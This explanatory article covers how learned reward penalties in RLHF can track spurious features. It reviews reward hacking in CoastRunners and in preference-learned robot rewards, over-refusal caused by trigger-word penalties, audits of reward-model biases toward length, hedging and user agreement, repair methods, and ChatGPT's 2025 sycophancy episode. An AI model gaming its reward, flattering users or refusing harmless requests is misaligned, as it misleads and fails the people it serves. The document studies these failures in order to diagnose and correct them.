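# Whether Learned Reward Penalties Track the Right Features of Model Outputs

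## What a learned penalty is and what it should track

Language models are programs that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train them partly by scoring their answers to prompts and making high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty is any part of the score that lowers it because the answer has, or seems to have, a certain feature, such as being harmful, false, padded or insulting. Some penalties follow a fixed rule, such as a count of tokens. Nobody has a formula for harm or rudeness, so developers train a second model to recognise such features from examples and use its output as a learned penalty.

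Features of training examples are often correlated. Harmful requests often contain certain words, for example, and padded answers are long. The feature that justifies a penalty is its target. A spurious feature is one that is correlated with the target in the training data but doesn't itself justify the penalty. A scorer trained on harmful requests may learn to respond to the harm or to the words that often accompany it. Its scores on the training data would be much the same either way, but its scores on other data could be very different.

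### From a score to a changed model

The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a way of choosing actions. Here it means the language model, treated as a set of probabilities over the outputs it could write for a given prompt. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (also known as the RLHF Book) describes the usual training sequence. Developers first teach a raw text predictor the question-and-answer format. They then collect human judgements of answers and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the policy writes several answers to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of better-scoring answers more probable and those of worse-scoring answers less probable.

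The policy receives only a score in that last stage. If answers that open with an apology score higher for any reason, apologies become more common.

### Learning the score from comparisons

People find it hard to give an answer a consistent mark out of ten and easier to say which of two answers is better. The usual training data for a reward model are therefore preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns these comparisons into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the formula puts the probability that a judge prefers A at

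P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that the judge chooses A is 50%. If A is 2 points ahead, it is about 88%. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum over all pairs of the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the chosen answer. A pair adds about 0.13 to this loss if the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below.

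The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 points to every answer to a prompt does not change the result, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, points out that one number has to represent helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The label also records only that an answer lost, not whether the judge rejected it because it was dangerous or because it was long-winded.

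### Subtracting a penalty

The score that drives training often has more than one part. Lambert writes the general form as the reward model's score minus a weighted deduction:

training score = r(x, y) − λ × penalty(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and λ (lambda) is a weight. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised length this way, deducting λ times the number of tokens divided by 100. At λ = 4, every additional hundred tokens lowered an answer's score by 4 points. The answers got shorter, but the policy also became overconfident.

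Most implementations as of 2026 also subtract a KL term, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the policy with a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from which training started. For each answer the policy writes, the program subtracts the log of the answer's probability under the reference from the log of its probability under the policy. An answer that has become eight times as likely as it was at the start contributes log 8, about 2.1. The KL term is the average of these differences over the policy's answers.

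The KL term is meant to limit over-optimisation, in which, as the RLHF Book explains, raising an imperfect score first improves what the score stands for and then makes it worse. Lambert's examples of over-optimised output include repeated text, sudden changes of language and mathematical reasoning that can be followed but ends in a badly wrong answer. The KL term restrains all movement away from the reference, useful or not. It can limit the damage from a penalty on the wrong feature, but it cannot correct the penalty.

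The KL term also shows why the size of a penalty matters as much as its direction. Write β (beta) for the weight on the KL term. If training reached its theoretical optimum, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to

(probability under the reference) × e^(score / β)

If two answers start out equally likely and equally well scored, deducting 2 points from one makes it about 0.14 times as likely as the other when β = 1, and about 0.02 times as likely when β = 0.5. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce different policies, as Lamparth and colleagues point out. A test of ranking accuracy can therefore miss a penalty of the wrong size.

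### Signals that shape an answer and signals that stop it

Some signals shape an answer, for example by making it shorter or politer, but the user still gets one. Others stop the model by making it refuse, abstain because it doesn't know enough, or declare a task finished. An error in a shaping signal makes the answer somewhat worse, whereas an error in a stopping signal can deprive the user of everything they asked for or let through an output that should have been withheld.

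A penalty meant to make a model's answers more careful can train it to refuse instead if the penalty is too large. Suppose a helpful answer is worth 1 point and a refusal 0. A deduction of 0.4 leaves the answer at 0.6, so the policy still does best to answer, and to find a wording that avoids the deduction if there is one. A deduction of 3 leaves the answer at −2, which is worse than refusing.

Work on safety training uses something close to this. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states the resulting problem as maximizing reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ, the weight on the cost, using a moving average of the cost model's outputs to adjust λ.

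*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) compared a moving weight with a fixed weight of 30. With the moving weight, nearly half of the unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around safety training) fell below the safety threshold. With the fixed weight, all answers to both ordinary and jailbreak prompts did. But the fixed weight also heavily penalised safe answers near the threshold, and many answers lost much of their helpfulness score. The paper counts an answer as safe if it scores below 0.5 on the cost model's own scale, so the result is not evidence that the cost model recognises harm correctly. Even if it does, a weight of 30 is too crude for borderline answers.

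### The target and the three questions

Reward hacking means gaining a high score in a way that does not serve the score's purpose. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that these points would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

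DeepMind (2020) classed the points as a shaping reward, which is given on the way to a goal to make learning easier. Such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are potential-based. Roughly, this means that they add reward for progress and subtract the same amount when that progress is reversed, so going in a circle yields no net reward.

The game's designers had written the boat's score by hand, and OpenAI suggested that a small amount of human feedback, among other remedies, might have stopped the circling. Learning a reward from preferences is one way to use such feedback, but Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a reward learned this way can still lead to bad behaviour. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 preference pairs, with labels computed from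 a known true reward and therefore free of human error. The learned rewards picked the better behaviour in 92.8% to 97.6% of held-out pairs, but the policies trained on them mostly performed badly. A robot that should have scratched an itch succeeded in 1.3% of attempts, against 97% for a policy trained on the true reward. A robot arm that should have reached a point in space succeeded in 10%, against 83% with the true reward.

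The third task, feeding a person with a spoon, shows the mechanism best. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the distance between them correlated with the signed difference between their positions, which is positive on one side of the mouth and negative on the other. The learned reward came to depend on the signed difference, so it kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and moved behind the person's head. On this learned reward, the resulting policy scored 277, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 124. The failure therefore came from the reward, not from poor optimisation.

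The held-out pairs in this experiment are an audit set, a fixed collection of outputs on which researchers test a reward model before using it. The outputs the policy later produces form the policy-induced distribution. This can differ greatly from the audit set because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including behaviour that nobody has compared. Tien and colleagues found that higher validation accuracy coincided with a worse policy in some experiments.

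Three questions separate the ways in which a penalty can go wrong:

1. Is the target a sound reason to penalise the output, or to stop?
2. Does the signal respond to that target?
3. Does the trained model come to respond to it?

A length penalty has a questionable target, because the real fault is padding and some questions need long answers. The feeding robot's target, food in the mouth, was sound, but its signal responded to a stand-in for that target. The trained model can also go wrong when the signal is right. Tien and colleagues point to earlier work on goal misgeneralisation, in which agents trained on a correct reward still learned to follow something that had only accompanied the reward during training.

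### A detector that is right for the wrong reason

Suppose a developer wants to penalise a model for complying with harmful requests and trains a scorer on 100 labelled requests. The scorer learns to detect only one trigger word, such as "kill", which also appears in questions about weeds and frozen computer programs.

| Kind of request | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the trigger word | 45 | 5 |
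| Harmful, without it | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless, with the trigger word | 5 | 45 |
| Harmless, without it | 45 | 45 |

In training, the word detector correctly classifies 45 harmful and 45 harmless requests out of 100, so it is 90% accurate. A test on further requests from the same source would give about the same figure. In use, the same detector catches 5 of the 10 harmful requests and penalises 45 of the 90 harmless ones, so its accuracy falls to 50%. This happens because the requests have changed so that half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones contain the word, which therefore no longer helps distinguish between them.

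A second scorer does detect harm, but it misjudges one in ten harmful requests and one in ten harmless ones. It also scores 90% in training. In use, it catches 9 of the 10 harmful requests and clears 81 of the 90 harmless ones, so its accuracy stays at 90%. Both scorers have the same audit figure.

Changing the weight λ doesn't fix the word detector either, because it only trades one kind of error for another. Suppose again that a refusal is worth 0, and that the rest of the score gives 1 point for complying with any request, harmful or not. If the penalty is smaller than 1, the policy scores highest by complying with everything, including the harmful requests that the detector caught. If the penalty is larger than 1, the policy scores highest by refusing every request that contains the trigger word, including 45 harmless ones.

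The same problem can arise even with a scorer that never misjudges harm. On the same 100 training requests, a policy that refuses whenever the trigger word appears, and otherwise complies, still makes the right choice on 90. Only the other ten train it to base its refusals on harm instead. If the policy keeps relying on the word, it will refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal.

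### Why preference pairs alone cannot identify the target

Those ten requests are the developer's only evidence for telling the word from the harm. Without them, the word and the harm would always occur together. Suppose the reward model deducts *a* points from an answer that is harmful and *b* points from an answer that contains the word. In every relevant preference pair, the rejected answer would have both features and the chosen answer would have neither. Their scores would then differ by *a* + *b*, and the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on that difference.

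If a difference of 2 points fits the judges' choices, then *a* = 2 with *b* = 0, *a* = 0 with *b* = 2, and *a* = 1 with *b* = 1 all fit them equally well. Each gives the chosen answer a probability of 88% in every pair, so the training loss is identical. More pairs of the same kind would not change that. The three reward models differ only on answers that the data do not contain. For a harmless answer that contains the word, the first deducts nothing, the second deducts 2 points, and the third deducts 1.

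Researchers treat this as a general limit on what comparisons can establish. Lamparth and colleagues note that many reward functions explain the same preferences, however large the sample, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes the problem in terms of hidden causes, which in general cannot be recovered from observed data without added assumptions. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) draws a diagram in which some features of an answer cause its true reward and others, such as length or style, do not, and requires the learned reward to stay the same when only the others change. This requirement is sensible, but someone has to decide which features cause the true reward, and the preference labels will not always be enough to decide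 that.

Partial overlap is a problem too. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model trained on preference pairs comes to rely on a spurious feature. The feature may be more common in the preferred outputs, so that it predicts the label directly, or it may be correlated with the features that matter and predict the label through them. Both patterns come from the data source, so collecting more pairs from that source doesn't remove them. The formal result covers simplified policies whose score is a weighted sum of features, but the paper also tests its methods on neural networks and language models.

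Their remedy is to add a different kind of pair, called a tie. A tie consists of two equally good answers that differ only in the spurious feature, and training counts each as the winner half the time. In the example above, these would be two equally harmless answers, one with the trigger word and one without. Their scores differ only by *b*, so the loss on the pair is lowest when *b* is zero. With enough weight on the ties, the deduction has to move to *a*, where it belongs. Moya and colleagues make their ties by applying a known transformation to a preferred answer, which alters its spurious features and leaves the rest nearly intact. The missing information therefore comes from a person who has decided that the word is irrelevant and knows how to change it without changing much else.

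A counterfactual pair is two outputs that differ in one feature and are otherwise as alike as possible. Such pairs are as useful for testing a reward model as for training one. If a trained model's score changes when only one word in the output changes, the score depends on that word.

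## What five reward models respond to

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran tests of this kind on five reward models that anyone can download. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and share a training procedure but start from different language models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 8 billion and 0.6 billion. Another, from the research institute AllenAI, starts from the same Llama model. The oldest is a 2023 model built on a network called DeBERTa by the open-source project OpenAssistant. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores good answers above bad ones, accuracy ranged from 26.4% for the DeBERTa model to 89.4% for Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the public leaderboard at the time.

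Most of the tests use questions with known answers: school mathematics (GSM8K), exam questions from 57 subjects (MMLU), and two more general collections, PlausibleQA and BigBench. The researchers could therefore hold correctness fixed while they changed something else. The main results, in per cent or percentage points, were:

| Test | DeBERTa | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B |
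|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short correct solution scores above a wrong one | 49.5 | 79.3 | 84.9 | 81.2 | 75.2 |
| Long correct solution scores above a wrong one | 83.7 | 67.5 | 71.0 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | 9.4 | 30.6 | 23.1 | 22.6 | 27.1 |
| Spread in accuracy as the correct option moves from A to D (GSM8K, standard deviation) | 27.7 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 7.6 |
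| Agreement with a user who is wrong | 63.3 | 43.1 | 23.7 | 58.3 | 30.8 |
| Agreement with a user who is right | 60.2 | 84.0 | 95.9 | 99.6 | 89.3 |

### Length

For the length test, a small Llama model tried each GSM8K problem 100 times. The researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, of similar average length (171 and 184 words). The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be much wordier, averaging 477 words. Each reward model scored the incorrect solution against both the short and long correct ones. If length made no difference, the correct solution would win equally often in both comparisons.

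DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct solution was short, but chose it 83.7% of the time when it was long. The model could not tell right from wrong on these problems, so its higher accuracy came from a preference for length. The four newer models preferred shorter solutions, and the accuracy of AllenAI's model fell by 25 points when the correct solution was longer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that doing so can introduce a bias against long answers.

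One weakness of the test is that the long solution is a small model's rewrite, while the short one is an original. The three hundred extra words may contain mistakes or confusing passages that a careful human judge would also mark down, so part of the drop could be justified.

### Hedging and stated confidence

Fein and colleagues set out the order in which a competent reward model should score four answers. Write C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one, and add U if the answer opens with an expression of uncertainty:

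r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

Hedging should slightly lower a reward model's score for a right answer and slightly raise it for a wrong one. The test added a fixed opening like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and left the rest of the answer unchanged.

The scores mostly violated the last part of that order. On GSM8K, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer above the blunt wrong answer in only 0.7% of cases. The one exception was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, at 62.6%. The penalty for hedging was also large enough to outweigh correctness. Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a blunt wrong one on only 26.5% of GSM8K questions.

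The penalty on hedging hardly varied with whether the reward model ranked the answers correctly. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct wording of the correct answer above the hedged wording 99.7% of the time on questions where it otherwise ranked the options correctly, and 98.6% of the time on questions where it did not. The penalty would be defensible if it applied mainly to the first group, but training on these scores would discourage a policy from expressing doubt whether or not the doubt was warranted.

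In a related test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. They then measured the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, between that label and whether the model picked the right answer. Skywork-Llama-8B had the highest correlation at 0.35, followed by AllenAI at 0.27 and Skywork-Qwen-8B at 0.18. The other two were close to zero.

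### Answer order, agreement and style

Reward models also respond to an answer's position among the options. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the four newer models generally scored the correct answer higher when it came first than when it came last. The size of the effect depended heavily on the task. When the options appeared in a sentence instead of a lettered list, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed between first and last position by 24.3 points on GSM8K and 0 points on BigBench.

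To test for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice), the researchers added a line to each question in which the user proposes an answer. They kept only questions that the reward model got right without the line, because giving some weight to the user's guess can be reasonable when the model can't identify the right answer. On the remaining questions, the rate of agreement with a wrong user should be 0%, but it ranged from about 24% for Skywork-Qwen-8B to 63% for DeBERTa. AllenAI's model favored the user's answer almost every time when it was correct, but also more than half the time when it was wrong.

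The last test examined whether rewards correlate with an answer's resemblance to a particular language model's writing. For each of ten models, the researchers calculated the answer's probability under that model, adjusted for length, and subtracted the median for the other nine. A high result means the answer is unusually similar to that model's own text. Across 4,800 answers to real user prompts, written by 24 different models, the correlation between this measure and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. The strongest correlation, 0.37, was between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's scores and resemblance to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's style, and it accounts for roughly 14% of the variation in the ranking.

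All five reward models gave higher scores to text that resembled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including the two that started from Llama. A bias towards the reward model's own base model can't explain the result for those two. Fein and colleagues suspect the cause is the preference data, in which text from a few model families is very common. Alternatively, answers that resemble a capable model's writing may be better on average, which a correlation can't rule out.

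### Finding what moves a score

On RewardBench 2, the scores of all four newer models rise with answer length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. But lengthening a correct maths solution lowered its chance of winning, so the correlations alone don't show that the models reward length itself. The tasks differ, which may account for some of the discrepancy. Longer answers in a benchmark can also be better for other reasons, and a simple correlation doesn't separate those reasons from length.

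Regression can separate some of these influences. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, applied it to the 160,800 preference pairs in a public Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to label every answer for 19 features, such as harmlessness, eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted the equation

score = α (for the prompt) + sum over features of β × (1 if the answer has the feature, otherwise 0) + error

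Each β, called a feature imprint, estimates how many points its feature adds when the other labelled features stay the same. The term α absorbs whatever both answers to a prompt have in common.

One comparison covered two OpenAssistant reward models built on DeBERTa, one trained before the Anthropic pairs were added to its data and one after. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09 points, and the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The later model's scores ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. Training therefore moved the score towards the intended target, though eloquence still earned points of its own.

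A regression of this kind can control only for features that someone has labelled. If harmless answers were also more apologetic, and apology was not among the 19 features, the estimated effect of harmlessness would include the effect of apology. The labels also introduce error, because some of them changed when a different language model assigned them. An imprint is good evidence about which features to investigate, but it doesn't establish that changing a feature would change the score.

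Counterfactual pairs test that directly. A program can make perfect pairs for a fixed opening phrase, such as the hedge in the uncertainty test. Changing tone, complexity or length requires rewriting the answer, which usually changes other things too. Revel and colleagues had a small language model restyle 1% of their pairs while preserving the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Among the features they checked, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new disagreement rose by 13% when the chosen answer became less positive and by 12% when the rejected answer became more positive.

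Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a way to make imperfect rewrites more useful. They define the effect of a feature as the average change in score if it were switched on and everything else in the answer stayed as it was:

effect = average of [r(answer with the feature) − r(same answer without it)]

Their method has three steps:

1. Ask a language model to rewrite the answer without the feature, changing nothing else.
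2. Ask it to rewrite the result so that the feature returns.
3. Compare the scores of the two rewrites, and leave the original out.

If an answer initially lacks the feature, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. Both texts in the comparison have been through the rewriting model, so any change the model habitually makes appears in both and cancels out.

One of their examples is a film review that starts with a vowel and is full of typing errors. It scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the spelling without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. A second rewrite, which starts with a vowel again but keeps the corrected spelling, also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero. In the full experiment, as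 the researchers added more errors to reviews that started with vowels, estimates from single rewrites and from plain averages fell further below zero, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed close to zero. The method is cheap, at about $60 for 25,000 reviews.

The unintended changes cancel only if they are equally likely in both directions of rewriting and change the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Length could break the first condition. If lengthening an answer tends to introduce mistakes and shortening it does not, the mistakes appear in only one of the two texts, and the method attributes the resulting drop in score to length. Reber and colleagues also concede that there is no ground truth for checking the quality of a rewrite, so someone has to read a sample and judge its quality.

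Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length in leading reward models when they used double rewriting than when they compared averages. They suggest that much of the reported "length bias" may come from how people measured it. One of the models they tested had been retrained to correct several biases in another, including length bias. The retraining reduced length bias less than the plain averages implied, and it may have introduced a penalty on complexity.

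This is relevant to the maths test of Fein and colleagues, which compares an original short solution with a rewritten long one. A double-rewrite version would shorten the long solution again and compare the two rewrites. Until someone runs that version, the direction of the bias in the newer models is better supported than its size.

### Removing a direction from a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues propose mechanistic reward shaping, a way to repair a reward model without expensive retraining. A reward model first turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and a small final layer then turns this list into a score. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If wordy answers tend to lie further along one direction in that space than concise ones, removing that direction should stop the final layer from using it.

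To find the direction, the researchers take pairs of answers with and without the feature. They average the representations of each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the difference to length 1. This is called a difference of means. If p is the resulting direction and h is the representation of a new answer, the repaired representation is

h′ = h − α (p · h) p

Here p · h measures how far the answer lies along p, and α sets how much of that component to remove. An α of 1 removes all of it. To correct several biases at once, the researchers first adjust the directions to be at right angles to each other, then remove each one.

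The repair's effect on the score is easy to calculate if the final layer is a weighted sum, as it usually is. Suppose each unit along p adds 0.4 points. The repair then takes 2 points from an answer 5 units along p and 0.4 points from an answer 1 unit along it. It therefore works like a learned penalty, except that the model's own weights determine the amount, rather than a developer's choice of λ. If the reward model had been penalising the feature, the repair adds the lost points back.

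In the maths test, the repair raised AllenAI's accuracy with long correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%, and Skywork-Qwen-8B's from 71.0% to 81.4%. Accuracy with short solutions moved by less than one point in all four newer models. Skywork-Llama-8B barely changed. DeBERTa's accuracy with long solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%. The repair closed DeBERTa's gap between long and short solutions by removing its preference for length, but did not give it the ability to recognise a correct solution.

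For hedging, the repair reduced the average loss of accuracy from over 22 points to almost nothing, but it also weakened a preference that the researchers wanted to keep. When a reward model ranks the options correctly, it should score a direct correct answer above a hedged one. The newer models nearly always did so before the repair, but afterwards they did so in only 56% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The result is still an improvement, because the repaired models tended to favour direct answers when they were right and mostly favoured hedged ones when they were wrong.

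Results for answer order were mixed. DeBERTa's spread on GSM8K fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, while Skywork-Llama-8B's spread with lettered options did not improve on any dataset.

The repaired models lost little general accuracy. The five models' average on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, both after the length repair alone and after a combination of repairs. The largest fall in a single model was 2.3 points, within the 5-point limit that Fein and colleagues had set.

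The size of the scores can change even when accuracy does not. For one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction cut the average gap between good and bad answers from 20.2 points to 5.2. With the same β, the KL term would then weigh about four times as much relative to the reward.

The researchers also tested the repair with best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes many answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one. This is closer to training than their earlier tests. With 64 answers to each maths question, the repair reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, and the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, four of the five reward models picked better answers after the repair, once the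 results were adjusted for length, but AllenAI's picked worse ones. The researchers also had to find a new length direction for AlpacaEval, because the best direction depends on the kind of prompt.

These experiments compare answers to the same prompt, as the training algorithm does. An earlier correction by Huang and colleagues estimates the relation between length and reward over all prompts together. On AlpacaEval, it cut the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average correlation among answers to a single prompt was still 0.116, slightly larger than before any correction. A correction can therefore appear to work on the whole dataset and still fail among the answers the policy is choosing between. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy on the repaired scores. Such a policy could still turn out badly, since the one that Lamparth and colleagues trained with a length penalty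 wrote shorter answers but became overconfident.

Removing the direction for agreement with the user did not reliably reduce sycophancy. It lowered Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong users on BigBench from 36.5% to 16.0%. But the direction encodes agreement whether the user is right or wrong, so on questions that the reward model got wrong by itself, its agreement with users who were right also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On GSM8K, AllenAI's agreement with wrong users rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and its agreement with users who could have corrected it fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

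A further test supports this explanation. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal representations to distinguish agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. It scored between 0.49 and 0.77 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same kind of classifier scored between 0.84 and 1.00 when distinguishing long answers from short ones. There may be no single direction for mistaken agreement that one could remove.

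Fein and colleagues put sensitivity to style in the same resistant group, but with less evidence. Removing one direction lowered the style classifier's performance from between 0.66 and 0.85 to between 0.53 and 0.62, much as it did for length. They argue that style is too entangled with content for a simple repair, which is plausible, but they don't report trying to remove it and measuring the scores again.

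### Repairs made during training

A developer who is about to train a reward model can change the training objective instead. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) proposes a method called PRISM, which starts from a list of features that the reward should not depend on. Simple rules measure length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates features such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. PRISM then adds two terms to the usual training loss.

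One term compares the chosen and rejected answers on the listed features. It is close to 1 if they are alike and close to 0 if they are very different. The loss for a pair becomes

−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − λ₁ × similarity )

where σ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability in the Bradley-Terry formula. When two answers match in length and tone, the reward model has to score the chosen one slightly further ahead to reach the same loss. Such pairs therefore count for more, and they are the ones in which length and tone cannot explain the judge's choice. The extra margin is small, since λ₁ never exceeds 0.1. The other term penalises any correlation between the reward and a listed feature within each batch of training examples.

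PRISM averaged 87.8% on the original RewardBench, against 87.0% for the best competing method and 83.6% for ordinary training on the same base model. On RM-Bench, which contains subtle differences in style and content, its average of 71.0% was the highest of the models listed. On the hardest of that benchmark's three levels, however, it scored 46.9%, below the 53.0% of URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B. Ye and colleagues also report near-zero correlations between PRISM's scores and length, tone and sycophancy. This confirms that the training term worked as intended, but for the reasons Reber and colleagues give, it does not show that changing an answer's length would leave its score unchanged.

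PRISM can only correct features that somebody has thought to list. CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tries to do without a list. It splits the internal representation into two parts, one meant for the causes of human preference and one for everything else, and the final layer sees only the first. Three further pressures shape the split:

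- A limit on information discourages the causal part from keeping more than it needs to predict the judges' choices.
- A second scorer tries to predict the choices from the other part, and the network learns to make that prediction fail.
- A reconstruction term requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation, so that the network cannot satisfy the other demands by discarding information.

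The paper reports more accurate reward models, better policies and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy, on both mathematics and dialogue. But the method splits information by whether it helps predict the preference labels, and a spurious feature may help a great deal. If judges in the training data usually chose the longer answer, length would be useful to the causal part, and the second scorer would push it out of the other part. The limit on information could still remove length where a better predictor makes it redundant. Where length and quality always occur together, the objective cannot separate them, and ordinary reward models trained on preference pairs have the same problem.

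Ties can supply the missing information. Moya and colleagues make the case for them in direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the arithmetic is the same for a learned reward. If the spurious feature is worth b points, the loss on a tie is

−½ log σ(b) − ½ log σ(−b)

The loss on a tied pair is 1.13 at b = 2 and reaches its minimum of 0.69 at b = 0. Its gradient with respect to b shrinks to zero as b approaches zero, so ties stop changing b once the spurious feature has no effect. Ordinary pairs in which the target and the spurious feature always occur together give b no such stopping point, however many a developer collects. Changing the mix of preference data also seems hard to control, since the curation meant to remove a length bias from the newer reward models in the audit appears to have overcorrected.

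Training on a tie has no effect if the model already gives the two answers the same score. *Selective Tie Learning* therefore estimates how much each tie in a fixed pool would reduce reliance on the spurious feature, and uses its limited training on the ties with the largest estimated effect. Good ties are much easier to produce for a trigger word than for sycophancy.

### When the feature carries information

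Many of the features these repairs suppress are informative. A longer answer may contain more of what the user needs, and a user's guess is often correct. A reward model that ignored these features completely could be worse than one that used them with some bias.

The stated-confidence test directly supports this objection. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between stated confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For AllenAI's model, removing them at half strength raised it from 0.27 to 0.33, but removing them at full strength cut it to 0.10. Skywork-Llama-8B, the best calibrated at the start, gained almost nothing at half strength and fell to 0.13 at full strength. Full removal therefore hurt the two models that already used stated confidence better. A developer has to tune α separately for each reward model, which requires questions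 with known answers.

The objection applies most strongly to methods that push a correlation to zero. If long answers in a batch are better, a reward that tracks quality will correlate with length, and PRISM's second term will penalise that correlation. The features Ye and colleagues extract even include helpfulness, which is much of what a reward model is supposed to measure.

The objection that length may be informative has less force against a well-made counterfactual test, because holding correctness fixed removes much of the information length might carry. Even then, indifference to length may not be the right goal. Most people would rather read a correct solution in 171 words than in 477, so a modest deduction for the longer one is reasonable. Fein and colleagues accept this, and require only that wordiness alone not make a reward model score a wrong answer above a right one.

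That standard concerns the size of the deduction. Suppose a correct solution earns 3 points. If tripling the length deducts 1 point, a long correct solution still scores higher than a short incorrect one, but if it deducts 4, the long correct solution scores lower. None of these methods can determine how large the deduction should be relative to the reward for correctness, and the right ratio may differ between tasks. Even a 1-point deduction would make shorter answers more probable in training, which might suit a maths solution but harm an explanation of how to take a medicine.

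## Two reward signals in ChatGPT that favoured the wrong thing

Fein and colleagues did not train a policy in their tests, but OpenAI has described two cases in which a reward signal changed a model that the public was using. OpenAI believes one signal contributed to ChatGPT flattering its users. The other made ChatGPT mention goblins frequently. Both signals were meant to reward good features rather than penalize bad ones, but because only differences between scores matter, a bonus for agreeable answers is also a penalty on answers that disagree.

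### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

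OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings carry information about quality, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But if ChatGPT praises a user's plan to quit a job, the user can press thumbs-up long before finding out whether the plan was any good. According to the first account, OpenAI's main mistake was concentrating too much on short-term feedback.

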